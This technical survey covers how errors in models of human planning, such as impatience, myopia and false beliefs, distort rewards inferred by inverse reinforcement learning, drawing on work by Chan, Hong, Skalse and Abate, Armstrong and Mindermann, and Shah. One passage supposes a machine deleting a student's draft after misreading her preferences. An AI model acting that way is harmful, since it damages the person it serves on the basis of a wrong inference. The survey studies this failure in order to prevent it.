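The learner's score was its log loss, −ln of the probability it gave the true reward function. A learner that is certain and right scores 0. One that ignores the person's behaviour and considers all 64 candidates equally likely scores ln 64, or about 4.16.

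One learner knew the person's planner, while another assumed random noise with β = 10. For some biased people, the second learner scored worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. Whether the learner's model of the planner was right mattered much more than which bias the person had. Chan and colleagues found the same harm from a wrong model in a driving simulation.

Log loss grows without limit as a wrong prediction becomes more confident, so this result looks more dramatic than it might if measured by lost reward. In the example with two rewards, the noise-only learner scores 20.0 and the prior scores ln 5, or 1.61. But the prior can also lead to better decisions. Under the prior, the far reward is worth 2 on average, or 1.40 after discounting, so a machine that uses the prior correctly takes the person there. After watching her, the noise-only learner estimates the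 far reward at only 0.32 after discounting, so it takes her to the near reward and she loses about 1.9 in reward.

### A roughly correct model of the bias

Nobody will know a real person's planner exactly, so Chan and colleagues also gave the learner models that were only partly right. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noise. They then tested two myopic people, one with a low discount factor and one with a fixed look-ahead, and gave the learner the other person's form of myopia. The learner still did better than one that assumed noise.

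In the example, a learner that assumes any look-ahead from three to six moves predicts that the person will take the near route whatever the far reward is worth. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.5 makes the same prediction, because she would then ignore any far reward below 16. But a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.8 predicts that she will go for any far reward above 2.4, so it wrongly rules out far rewards of 3 and 4. Simulations like these show that a rough model is often good enough, but they don't establish a general bound on the error.

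### Why a biased person can reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that a bias can make a person's goals easier to infer when the learner knows the bias, even though it makes the person's behaviour worse. For every bias except prospect bias, there was some strength at which the learner inferred the reward better than it did from a rational person.

A bias can make a person's rewards easier to infer, because many different reward functions lead to the same best behaviour. On the ice grid, a rational person who values the far reward at 4 detours around a hole to reach it, whether the near reward is worth 0 or 1 to her. A person who looks only five moves ahead goes for the near reward if it is worth 1 to her, so her route shows whether she values it. Optimism can have a similar effect. In one position, a rational person moves away from the hole whichever of the two rewards is larger, while an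 optimist risks falling in and moves towards the larger one.

The *mutual information* between the reward function and the person's behaviour measures how much a learner can find out:

I(R; behaviour) = H(R) − H(R | behaviour).

H(R) is the learner's average log loss before it sees the behaviour, and H(R | behaviour) is its average log loss afterwards if it has the right planner. The difference is 0 if the person behaves the same way under every candidate reward function. It reaches its maximum, H(R), if each candidate leads to different behaviour.

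Chan and colleagues proved two propositions about this quantity. The first is that there are problems of any size in which a rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward while some irrational person's behaviour reveals everything. In their construction, one action gives a positive reward and the others give none. A rational person always takes the rewarded action, so her behaviour does not show how large the reward is. The irrational person uses a different policy for each reward size, so the policy identifies the reward. With six states and two actions in each, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible policies, enough to identify 64 reward functions. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of irrationality is contrived.

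The second proposition concerns ordinary noise. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between an action with a reward of 1, 2, 3 or 4 and an action with no reward. A rational person always takes the first action. A noisily rational person with β = 1 takes it 73%, 88%, 95% or 98% of the time, depending on the reward, so the frequency identifies the reward. However, the proof assumes that the learner knows the person's exact choice probabilities. If the true reward is 4, the learner would need about 240 choices to favour 4 over 3 by 20 to 1.

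The size of the reward matters when a machine acts in a new situation. Suppose the first action now gives the reward with probability 2/7 and otherwise gives −1. It is worth taking only if the reward is at least 3. A machine that has watched a rational person always take the action cannot determine whether to take it now.

### The merging-car test

Chan and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation in which a driver tries to keep up speed while merging into the right lane, where there are two slower cars. The driver plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. The learner is given this number of steps and has to infer which of four weights the driver gives to keeping the target speed.

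| Planning horizon | Log loss | Information gained | Similarity of inferred to true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

With four equally likely weights, the learner starts with a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. At a horizon of 7, it learns almost nothing, because the driver merges between the two cars whatever the weight is. At horizons of 3 and 5, a driver who cares enough about speed instead leaves the road to overtake the front car.

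The log losses suggest how the four weights divide between these manoeuvres. If two weights led to each manoeuvre, the log loss would be 0.693, close to the result for a horizon of 3. If only one weight led the driver to overtake, it would be 0.824, exactly the result for a horizon of 5. Seeing the manoeuvre therefore narrows down the weight but does not identify it.

The last column comes from a different algorithm, which estimates all the reward weights at once. A similarity of 1 means that the inferred weights have the right proportions. Chan and colleagues also measured how well a car would drive with these weights, where 1 is the best possible drive and 0 is driving straight ahead at constant speed. The scores were 0.94, 0.98 and 0.86 at horizons of 3, 5 and 7, so the shortest horizon did not give the best driving. They started the algorithm's search at the true weights to keep it from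 getting stuck at a poor solution, which would not be possible with a real driver, whose true weights are unknown.

The simulation moved in steps of 0.1 seconds. If the planner used the same steps, the driver looked at most 0.7 seconds ahead, so the test compared only drivers with very short horizons.

Prospect bias may have been the exception because it changes only how large each reward seems. When a person chooses between two certain rewards, the larger one still seems larger, so she makes the same choice a rational person would, and it reveals no more about her preferences.

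### Limits of the comparison

These experiments used only simulated people, and most of the problems were small grids or randomly generated. Chan and colleagues describe their work as an analysis, not a practical algorithm, and say that a learner needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it. They suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, since this might reveal more about what they want. They did not test this with real people, who may find it hard to imitate a particular planning horizon.

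People also change how they plan as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that a correct model of human errors can improve reward inference, but that several well-known methods for this assume the person's policy never changes.

The noise-only learner was also at a disadvantage because its β was fixed at 10. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a wrong β need not do much harm when the person really is noisily rational, because the learner can make up for it by rescaling the rewards.

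Rescaling does not help in the example with two rewards, where a short-sighted person takes the near route although the far reward is four times as large. Lowering β to 1 reduces the learner's log loss after one walk from 20.0 to 2.7, but the loss rises to about 17 after ten such walks.

Fitting β to the same walks does not solve the problem either. Since she takes the near route every time, a high β and a low value for the far reward fit her behavior best. If the learner instead estimated β in a task with known rewards, the estimate might be close to 0, as in the two-option example, and the learner would then stay close to its prior. A fairer test would have included such a learner, which would probably have avoided the worst scores.

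### Estimating the horizon together with the reward

The learner in the merging test was given the driver's horizon, which a designer rarely knows. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that IRL must either assume the discount factor or fit it to the behaviour, and cites Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis for a Bayesian method of inferring it.

A low γ and a low far reward can explain the same choice. In the example, a person takes the near route whenever the far reward is below 1/γ⁴. She may value the far reward at less than 1, or she may value it at 4 and have a γ below 0.71. Even knowing γ is not enough to determine the reward. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour determines the reward function only up to a potential, an amount Φ(s) assigned to each state. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every step leaves the person's behaviour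 unchanged, because the amount added when she enters a state is subtracted when she leaves it.

Several people with the same goals but different horizons can provide the missing information. If a second person takes the far route, the far reward must be worth more than 1, whatever her discount factor. The first person's choice must then come from impatience. Differences in γ also help resolve the ambiguity created by the potential, because the added amounts cancel out only for the γ in the formula.

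In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) developed two algorithms that learn one shared reward function and a separate discount factor for each person. They tested the algorithms on three small simulated tasks, including a choice between a small reward nearby and a large one far away. When they searched over discount factors in steps of 0.01 for three simulated people, only the true discount factors allowed a shared reward function to reproduce everyone's behaviour.

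In one task with only two people, every pair of discount factors that the researchers tried had a reward function that fitted both people perfectly. About 40% of these reward functions worked badly in new tasks. A perfect fit to two people is therefore weak evidence that the learner has found the right discount factors. With three people, one of the algorithms failed to recover the exact discount factors, although it ranked them correctly. The method also assumes that everyone has the same reward function, which a designer would find hard to check.

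A learner with little data may do best by assuming a shorter planning horizon than the person's, even when the person is far-sighted. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) gave two IRL algorithms demonstrations from simulated experts who planned optimally with a discount factor of 0.99. The learner set aside 20% of the demonstrations, tried 20 discount factors on the rest and kept the one that best predicted the expert's held-out actions. In all four tasks, the discount factor that best matched the expert's policy was below 0.99.

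Xu and colleagues explain this as overfitting. With a longer horizon, the learner can choose from more policies, so it can more easily find one that fits a few demonstrations but is wrong elsewhere. This makes a short horizon useful for imitation, but it also makes biases harder to identify. The experts in the study were not myopic, so a low fitted discount factor may reflect too few demonstrations rather than a short-sighted person.

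Other methods represent limited planning more directly. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) models each person as having a computing budget, which sets how long a planning algorithm runs before the person acts. The learner infers this budget together with the person's goals. It matched or outperformed noisily rational models at inferring destinations from routes and intended meanings from human utterances, and at predicting moves in human chess games. The inferred budgets also correlated with players' skill and task difficulty, which suggests they measure something real about planning.

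However, fitting a horizon cannot correct every bias. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated a driver with limited attention who was more likely to include some kinds of object in the plan than others. The researchers then fitted a conventional IRL model to 100 of this driver's trips, adjusting the rewards, β, the rate of random choices and the discount factor together. Even the best combination did not capture how the driver behaved. They chose the scenario to show that this can happen, so the result doesn't indicate how often it does.

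### Foresight that changes from moment to moment

Real people don't always plan the same distance ahead. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which people planned less deeply under time pressure and stopped considering a line of play that began with a large loss. Their method trains several planners that share one reward function but count rewards over different numbers of steps. Another component uses the current situation to estimate how much weight each planner should have. Unlike Chan and colleagues' myopic person, who ignores everything beyond the horizon, these planners use a learned estimate of what comes later.

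Kim and colleagues tested the method on 52 people who crossed a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated motorway. The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched the person's actual action in rounds held out from training.

| Model | Road crossing | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL with a long horizon | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed horizon for everyone | 61.0% | 65.4% |
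| Horizon that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation without a reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The varying horizon clearly improved prediction, but it hardly changed the inferred reward. The rewards from the new method had an average correlation of 0.75 with those from standard IRL in the road-crossing task and 0.86 in the motorway task. Rewards from two training runs of the same method correlated only slightly more strongly in the first task, at 0.80 to 0.85, and about equally strongly in the second. Standard IRL may therefore have inferred roughly the right rewards despite its wrong horizon, or both methods may share some other error. The participants' true rewards are unknown, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

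The inferred horizons are also hard to interpret. Near other vehicles, the model gave more weight to short horizons in the road-crossing task and to long ones in the motorway task. More impulsive people seemed to shift further in the same direction as everyone else, but this relationship was not statistically significant in the road-crossing task, and the estimated shifts agreed poorly between training runs in the motorway task. Kim and colleagues call the inferred horizon a proxy for foresight and propose to test it by putting the same people under time pressure, which should shorten the horizon if it measures how far ahead they look.

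## How much a small error in the human model can distort the reward

Chan and colleagues showed in *Human irrationality* (2021) that treating a bias as noise can make the inferred reward much less accurate, but their simulations can't show how wrong a model may be before that reward becomes useless. Two mathematical analyses of this question seem to conflict. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, identified conditions under which a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate proved that there is no such guarantee for some errors, including a wrong discount factor, however small they are.

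### A tiny bias that misleads the learner

Hong and colleagues describe the reward by one or more parameters and measure reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They measure model error as the KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and those the learner's model predicts.

Their first result is negative. In an example based on theirs, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ × (1 − a)^(1 − θ). Small numbers give the highest reward if θ is close to 0, and large numbers do if it is close to 1. If she picks 0.99, a learner that assumes she is noisily rational with β = 1 infers that θ is close to 1.

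But suppose that people whose θ is close to 0 are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number within half a trillionth of 0.99. Even so, they pick such a number only about six times in 10,000, so the model is almost right, with a KL divergence of about 0.01. A learner that knew about this bias would conclude from the choice of 0.99 that θ is close to 0. The learner that uses the model is therefore wrong by almost as much as possible.

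Hong and colleagues proved that such a person exists for any data set, any assumed model and any divergence above zero, provided that actions vary continuously. The inferred parameters are then wrong by at least half the largest possible distance between two settings. However, the proof starts from the data and constructs a person biased toward exactly those actions, whereas real data come from a person whose biases are already set. If the person in the example made 100 choices, there would be a 94% chance that none fell in the misleading interval.

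### When the reward error stays in proportion

The second result is positive. If θ stands for the true parameters and θ̂ for the inferred ones, the expected reward error satisfies

E[‖θ̂ − θ‖²] ≤ (2/c) × d.

d is the KL divergence at the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. The number c measures how sharply the logarithm of an action's probability curves downwards as the reward parameters change. The bound requires c to be above zero for every state and action, a condition called *strong log-concavity*. The bound leaves out sampling error, because Hong and colleagues assume that a learner with the right model would recover the true parameters from the data.

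Suppose the learner has unlimited data. Because its model is slightly wrong, the true parameters fit the person's behaviour worse than a perfect model would, by d per action. The inferred parameters fit best under the learner's model, but they can't fit better than a perfect model, so they fit better than the true parameters by at most d. If the quality of the fit curves downwards at a rate of at least c, the inferred parameters are within √(2d/c) of the true ones.

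Suppose a person chooses between two options, A and B, and A is worth 1 more than B. With β = 1, the learner's model predicts that the person will choose A 73% of the time, but a slight bias lowers the actual rate to 70%. The divergence d is then 0.0024. If the learner considers differences in worth of up to 3 in either direction, c is 0.045, and the bound allows an error of up to 0.33. The actual error is 0.15, since the learner infers a difference of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. If a strong bias lowers the actual rate to 20%, the bound rises to 5.2 and no longer rules out a reversed preference.

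Strong log-concavity implies that once a rising reward makes an action less attractive, raising the reward further can't make the action attractive again. This often holds, but Hong and colleagues found a simple exception on a three-by-three grid. Moving up from the centre is best if the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. Two very different rewards can then explain the same move, and a small modelling error may change which one the learner infers. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could get a disastrously wrong reward without knowing it.

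For two biases, they also worked out how large d can be. If the learner assumes a discount factor of γ and an impatient person uses γ′, then

d ≤ 2N × R_max × |γ − γ′| / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ′)],

where N is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. A similar bound for false beliefs grows in proportion to the error in the believed transition probabilities. Both bounds can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula allows a divergence of 500, which is far too large to guarantee anything about the reward.

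### Simulated walkers and real pilots

Because the bounds are loose, experiments are a better guide to how large the errors usually are. Hong and colleagues first simulated walkers on three eight-by-four grids. A walker could head for a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. Lava squares trapped any walker that slipped into them. The learner had to infer which of 64 possible values between 1 and 4 was the goal's reward.

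Some walkers underestimated the chance of slipping, so they risked the lava to reach the goal. Others had too low a discount factor and favoured the waypoint. In both cases, the reward error increased with the divergence, but less than proportionally.

The same pattern appeared in a version of Lunar Lander where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots had a wrong belief about how strongly the engines would push the craft sideways, and others were still learning to fly.

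They then collected flights from ten people and trained a program to imitate them. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-center. The imitation program stood in for the human, and the learner's human model was a mixture of this program and a near-optimal pilot. As the imitation program's share of the mixture rose, both the divergence and the reward error fell, and there was no sign that a small model error caused a large reward error.

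The steady fall in error as the imitation program's share of the model grew is encouraging. The error had to disappear eventually, because a model made up entirely of that program is exactly right. But a psychologist's partly correct theory could be wrong in ways that no such mixture represents. The learner also had to infer only one number within a narrow range. On the grids, the true reward was 3 and the lowest candidate was 1, so the learner could never be wrong by more than 2.

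### Which errors the noisily rational model tolerates

Skalse and Abate asked what a learner can guarantee without such limits. In their framework, the learner has unlimited data but assumes one planner while the person uses another. It finds a reward function that would produce exactly the observed behaviour under the assumed planner. The assumed planner is *robust* to the difference if the inferred reward function is equivalent to the true one, whatever the true one is. Two reward functions can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

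For the noisily rational model, the first standard requires only that the best actions remain the most common, and the second allows only β to be wrong. If the learner assumes perfect choice, neither standard allows any error. The maximum-causal-entropy model, which assumes people are rewarded for keeping their actions random, ranks all policies correctly only if everything in it except the weight on randomness is right.

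*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that when a person's β differs from the assumed value, the resulting shortfall in her performance grows with the square of the difference. Halving a small difference therefore cuts the shortfall to about a quarter.

A person who is impatient or has false beliefs may choose the best action most often under many reward functions, but not under all. The noisily rational model is therefore not robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong transition probabilities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the result on transitions to every planner that derives behaviour from optimal Q-values, so changing only the rule for choosing between actions would not make the model robust to wrong transition probabilities.

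These standards treat a slight error in the ranking of policies like a complete reversal. Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore used a distance between reward functions called STARC in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. To calculate it, they remove the parts of each reward function that don't affect the ranking, scale what remains to the same size and compare the results. A distance of 0 means the two rankings are the same, and 1 means they are opposite. The distance is 0.5 between a reward function that prefers some policies to others and one that ranks all policies equally.

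Even by this measure, a learner whose discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong by any amount can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

Skalse and Abate also proved that no planner whose behaviour changes smoothly with the reward is robust to all small changes in behaviour. Suppose option A has a reward of 100.01 and option B has a reward of 99.99. With β = 1, the person chooses A 50.5% of the time, and a bias that lowers this to 49.5% reverses the inferred preference. The STARC distance is then 1, the maximum, although B's reward is only 0.02 lower than A's. The theorem doesn't cover a learner that can assume the person has clear preferences.

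### A slightly wrong discount factor

A wrong discount factor can cause larger losses. Skalse and Abate explain why with a three-state environment in which the person can go from the start to the end either directly or through a middle state.

Suppose going straight gives a reward of 100, while going through the middle gives nothing on the first step and 100.5 on the second. The person's discount factor is 0.98, but the learner assumes 0.99. At the start, she values the later reward at 0.98 × 100.5 = 98.49, which is 1.51 less than 100. With β = 1, she goes straight 82% of the time.

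From this share, the learner correctly infers the difference of 1.51. If it is given that the reward for going straight is 100, it can calculate that the later reward is worth 98.49 to her at the start. But it then divides by the wrong discount factor and gets 98.49/0.99 = 99.48. It therefore estimates the later reward as less than 100, when the true value is more than 100.

If a machine gave her the 100 instead, she would lose only 0.5. But the error grows with the delay. For a reward 50 steps away, the same learner infers only (0.98/0.99)^50, or 60%, of its true size.

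The error can also matter after a single step, if a large cost comes before a large reward. Suppose going straight pays nothing, while going through the middle costs 197 and then pays 200:

| Discount factor | Value of going through the middle |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | −197 + 198 = 1 |
| 0.98 | −197 + 196 = −1 |

Suppose that a discount factor of 0.99 reflects what she sincerely wants, but she acts on 0.98 because she is impatient. The route is worth taking, but she usually avoids it. A learner that assumes 0.99 and knows the immediate penalty infers a later reward of 196/0.99 = 197.98 instead of 200. By this estimate, the route makes her worse off, so a machine relying on it would discourage her from a worthwhile effort. Studying and exercise are similar, since the effort comes first and the benefit later.

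A smaller error in the discount factor can have the same effect if the amounts are larger. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.989, a cost of 1,979 and a reward of 2,000 again give values of 1 and −1. Since the theorem allows rewards of any size, any error in the discount factor, however small, can have this effect.

### A slightly wrong belief

False beliefs can cause the same kind of reversal. Suppose a gamble wins or loses 200, and the true chance of winning is 50.25%, so it gains 1 on average. A person who believes the chance is 49.75% expects to lose 1 on average and usually refuses. A learner that assumes she knows the odds infers the gamble is bad for her.

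Skalse and Abate give another example on a grid with no edges. On dry ground, each action moves the person one square in the chosen direction. On ice, she is equally likely to move straight or along either of the two neighbouring diagonals. These two reward functions illustrate the problem:

| Move | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
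| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On ice, choosing "right" is worth 1 on average under both functions, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Choosing "left" is worth −1, and the other two actions 0. Someone who believes she is on ice therefore behaves the same way under both functions and tends to go right. If the ground is actually dry and the learner assumes she knows this, it infers that she likes moving right. Under the second function, that is the opposite of what would be good for her.

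### Worst cases and typical cases

The second reward function is strange, because few people enjoy moving diagonally right but dislike moving straight right. Skalse and Abate's theorems cover every possible reward function, so a single strange case is enough to rule out a guarantee. Hong and colleagues' bound for impatience includes the largest possible reward, so it also becomes useless if rewards can be any size. Their experiments did not allow large costs and rewards that almost cancel, which is one reason the errors stayed small.

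Reversals can be rare, as in the three-state environment. Suppose each of the three rewards is drawn uniformly between −10 and 10. If the model assumes a discount factor of 0.99 but the person uses 0.98, the inferred preference between the routes reverses in about one case in 600. Even in those cases, the two routes differ in value by at most 0.1. If the last reward comes after 50 steps instead of one, reversals occur in about one case in 20.

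But real tasks are not random in this way. Suppose going straight has a reward of 0, the first step through the middle always has a reward between −10 and 0, and the last step always has a reward between 0 and 10. Reversals then occur in 1 in 200 cases when the delay is one step and in about 1 in 8 when it is 50 steps. Each reversal makes a worthwhile effort look like a mistake. An average over random rewards can therefore understate the harm that impatience does in the tasks where people most need help.

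Skalse and Abate describe how to turn a worst-case guarantee into a probable one. If a designer can name a set of reward functions that has a 95% chance of containing the true one, the guarantee only has to hold within that set. A learner that chooses from the set will then be right with at least 95% probability. For example, if the person cares about only one step, such as arriving at a particular place, no reward can offset another, and Skalse and Abate's argument about discount factors no longer applies. It is difficult to make the set small enough to exclude the bad cases without also excluding the true reward function.

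Even a cautious designer needs such limits. The designer could choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all reward functions that fit the person's behaviour. But *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves that if rewards have no limits, every policy has an infinite worst-case loss in some problems. In those problems, the method gives no reason to prefer one policy to another.

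Improving the model of the person is also not enough if the machine will act in a new environment. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, even a learner with the right model and unlimited data can't guarantee finding the optimal policies once the transitions or the discount factor change. Hong and colleagues measured errors in the reward parameters instead of performance because some new environments would magnify even a small disagreement about the reward. A partial remedy, based on a result that Rawat and Rust describe, is to observe people in environments with sufficiently different transitions.

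A designer can also test how much an inference depends on uncertain assumptions. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how steeply people discount cover a wide range, so the designer could repeat the inference with several discount factors from that range. In the example with a cost of 197, the route is worth −1 if the person acts on a discount factor of 0.99 and 1 if she acts on 0.98. Both values are calculated using 0.99, the discount factor she sincerely holds. Because the sign changes, the machine should ask her about the route before advising against it.

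## Learning the bias from data

All the corrections described so far require the designer to know which bias to expect, and a wrong guess can itself cause harm. Suppose a learner attributes the graduate student's missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting, when she actually underestimated the work. As Shah and colleagues point out, it might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake. A machine acting on this inference could delete her draft so that she would have to write it again. It would be safer if the learner could infer both how she plans and what she wants from her behaviour.

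*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone is never enough to learn a person's biases.

### Three explanations that fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann set aside the problem of limited data by assuming that the learner is given what the person would do in every situation. It only has to divide this behaviour into a planner and a reward function. A pair fits if the planner turns the reward function into exactly the observed behaviour. The learner cannot rule out any reward function, because each one fits when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs what the person does.

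Suppose Ben goes for a run every morning. Here are three pairs that fit:

| Planner | Reward for running | Reward for anything else | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | 1 | 0 | Ben wants to run |
| Always takes the worst action | −1 | 0 | Ben hates running and always acts against his own wishes |
| Runs whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Ben doesn't care what he does |

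The same method works for any behaviour because the learner can give a reward of 1 or −1 to whatever the person does in each situation. All three pairs predict Ben's actions perfectly, but a machine should make it easier for him to run if the first is correct, stop him if the second is correct, and need not do either if the third is correct.

Watching the person in more environments reduces many other ambiguities in IRL, but it need not reduce this one, since each pair can account for whatever Ben does in a new environment. The possible harm is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever policy the machine follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

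### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. This preference may seem to rule out the planner that always takes the worst action, because it looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann checked this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, as their measure of simplicity.

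Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Ben's behaviour is a million bits long. Running the planner on the reward function in any pair that fits also reproduces his behaviour, so the pair can't be much shorter than a million bits. The three pairs in the table are hardly any longer, because each needs only the program for his behaviour and a brief instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 to whatever this program does". If the instruction takes 200 bits, these pairs are within a few hundred bits of the shortest possible length.

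The true pair must also specify which of Ben's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann expect this to take a lot of extra information. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include such details. If the true pair is 1,000 bits longer than the program for Ben's behaviour, and the learner halves a pair's prior probability for every extra bit, each pair in the table starts out 2⁸⁰⁰ times as likely as the true one.

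We can only conjecture that the true pair is longer than the pairs in the table, because nobody can write it down and measure it. But a preference for short programs would fail even if the conjecture were wrong. The pairs in the table are so close to the minimum length that the true pair could be only slightly shorter. The true pair also has a mirror image of almost the same length, in which every reward changes sign and the planner pursues the opposite of the rewards it receives, so preferring short programs cannot even establish whether Ben wants something or wants to avoid it.

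The length of a program depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could represent the true pair by a single symbol, but designing that language would require already knowing the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the problem remains when the measure of simplicity includes running time as well as length. Limiting only the planner's complexity admits the first two pairs in the table, and limiting only the reward's complexity admits the third. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would probably still admit mixtures that treat Ben as rational in some situations and indifferent in others.

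### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People often agree when they infer each other's wishes, so they must be using more than observation and a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call the additional beliefs *normative assumptions*. These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The noisily rational model is a very strong assumption of this kind, and the question is whether a weaker one would be enough.

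Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This prevents the learner from fitting a different planner to every situation, but it doesn't rule out the mirror-image pair, because someone could act against her own wishes in every task. The learner therefore also needs either an assumption that the person is close to rational or some tasks with a known reward function. Reddy and colleagues used known-reward tasks to learn what players believed about their spacecraft. Even treating the reward as known assumes that the person is pursuing the assigned goal, and a player told to land between two flags may be more interested in finding out what the engines can do.

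Evidence from inside the decision process could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player whose hand would lose only to one unlikely pair of cards, but whose opponent is betting confidently. She stays in. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. In this situation, the two reward functions are opposites. If she were a computer program, an inspector who knew what the variables stood for could read the code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from his behaviour. Finding the equivalent in a human brain is much harder.

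Another idea is to infer which planners are likely by treating biases as the best use of limited mental effort in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this seems extremely difficult in practice and assumes that people want roughly what evolution favoured.

### A neural network as the planner

Shah and colleagues tested their assumptions on simulated people in 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Moves sometimes went sideways. The simulated people used six planners: a rational one, a Naive and a Sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic one, an overconfident one that exaggerated the chance of the most likely result, and an underconfident one that understated it. Each planner also had a noisy version, which applied the noisily rational rule to biased Q-values, for a total of 12 kinds of simulated people.

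The learner represented the planner by a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose layers imitate repeated Bellman updates. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs the probability of each action in each square. Adjustable numbers called weights control the updates, so the network can represent biased as well as rational planning. The learner can calculate how a small change to any weight or reward would affect the output, then make changes that bring the predictions closer to the person's behaviour. It learns the planner by adjusting the weights while the rewards are fixed, and infers the goal by adjusting the rewards while the weights are fixed.

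Shah and colleagues combined these steps in two algorithms, each using 8,000 examples of a person's complete policy in one grid. The known-reward algorithm learned the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. The near-rational algorithm, which had no known rewards, first trained the network to imitate simulated rational agents. It then used the network to make a first estimate of the rewards, and adjusted the network's weights and the rewards together to fit the biased behaviour.

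For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate either perfectly rational or noisily rational people and did not let it adapt. They also replaced the network with an exact planner for a nearly rational person. The table below shows the share of the maximum possible reward that a machine would collect if it planned perfectly with the inferred rewards. Each of the first two columns averages Shah and colleagues' results over six kinds of people.

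| Learner | People without noise | People with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect choice | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Known-reward algorithm | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Near-rational algorithm | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

### What the network gained and lost

On average, both learning algorithms did better than either fixed assumption. The known-reward algorithm gained most with noisy hyperbolic discounters, reaching about 98.5% for the Naive type and 98.8% for the Sophisticated type. Neither fixed assumption exceeded 78% for either type.

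The exact planner gave the opposite result when people acted without noise. When they were fully rational, it reached 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the known-reward algorithm. (Shah and colleagues' text gives 86.2% for the near-rational algorithm, but their detailed results give 88.5% and list 86.2% for a variant that adjusted weights and rewards in turn.) The exact planner also beat the known-reward algorithm for all five biased types without noise, although it modelled none of their biases. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the bias was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with an approximate one.

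That conclusion holds less well for noisy people. The exact planner did worse than the known-reward algorithm for five of the six noisy types, and it reached only 8.7% for a noisily rational person. Its scores for noisy people were close to those of the network that assumed perfect choice, which suggests it allowed for too little noise. An exact planner with a fitted β might have done well for both groups, but the comparison did not include one.

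The experiment also illustrates the impossibility result. Shah and colleagues tried the near-rational algorithm without its rational starting point, so it adjusted an untrained network and the rewards together. The rewards it inferred led to an average of only 2.6% of the maximum. This average was the same for all 12 kinds of people, so the learner may have put everything it learned into the planner, as in the explanation that Ben runs whatever the rewards are.

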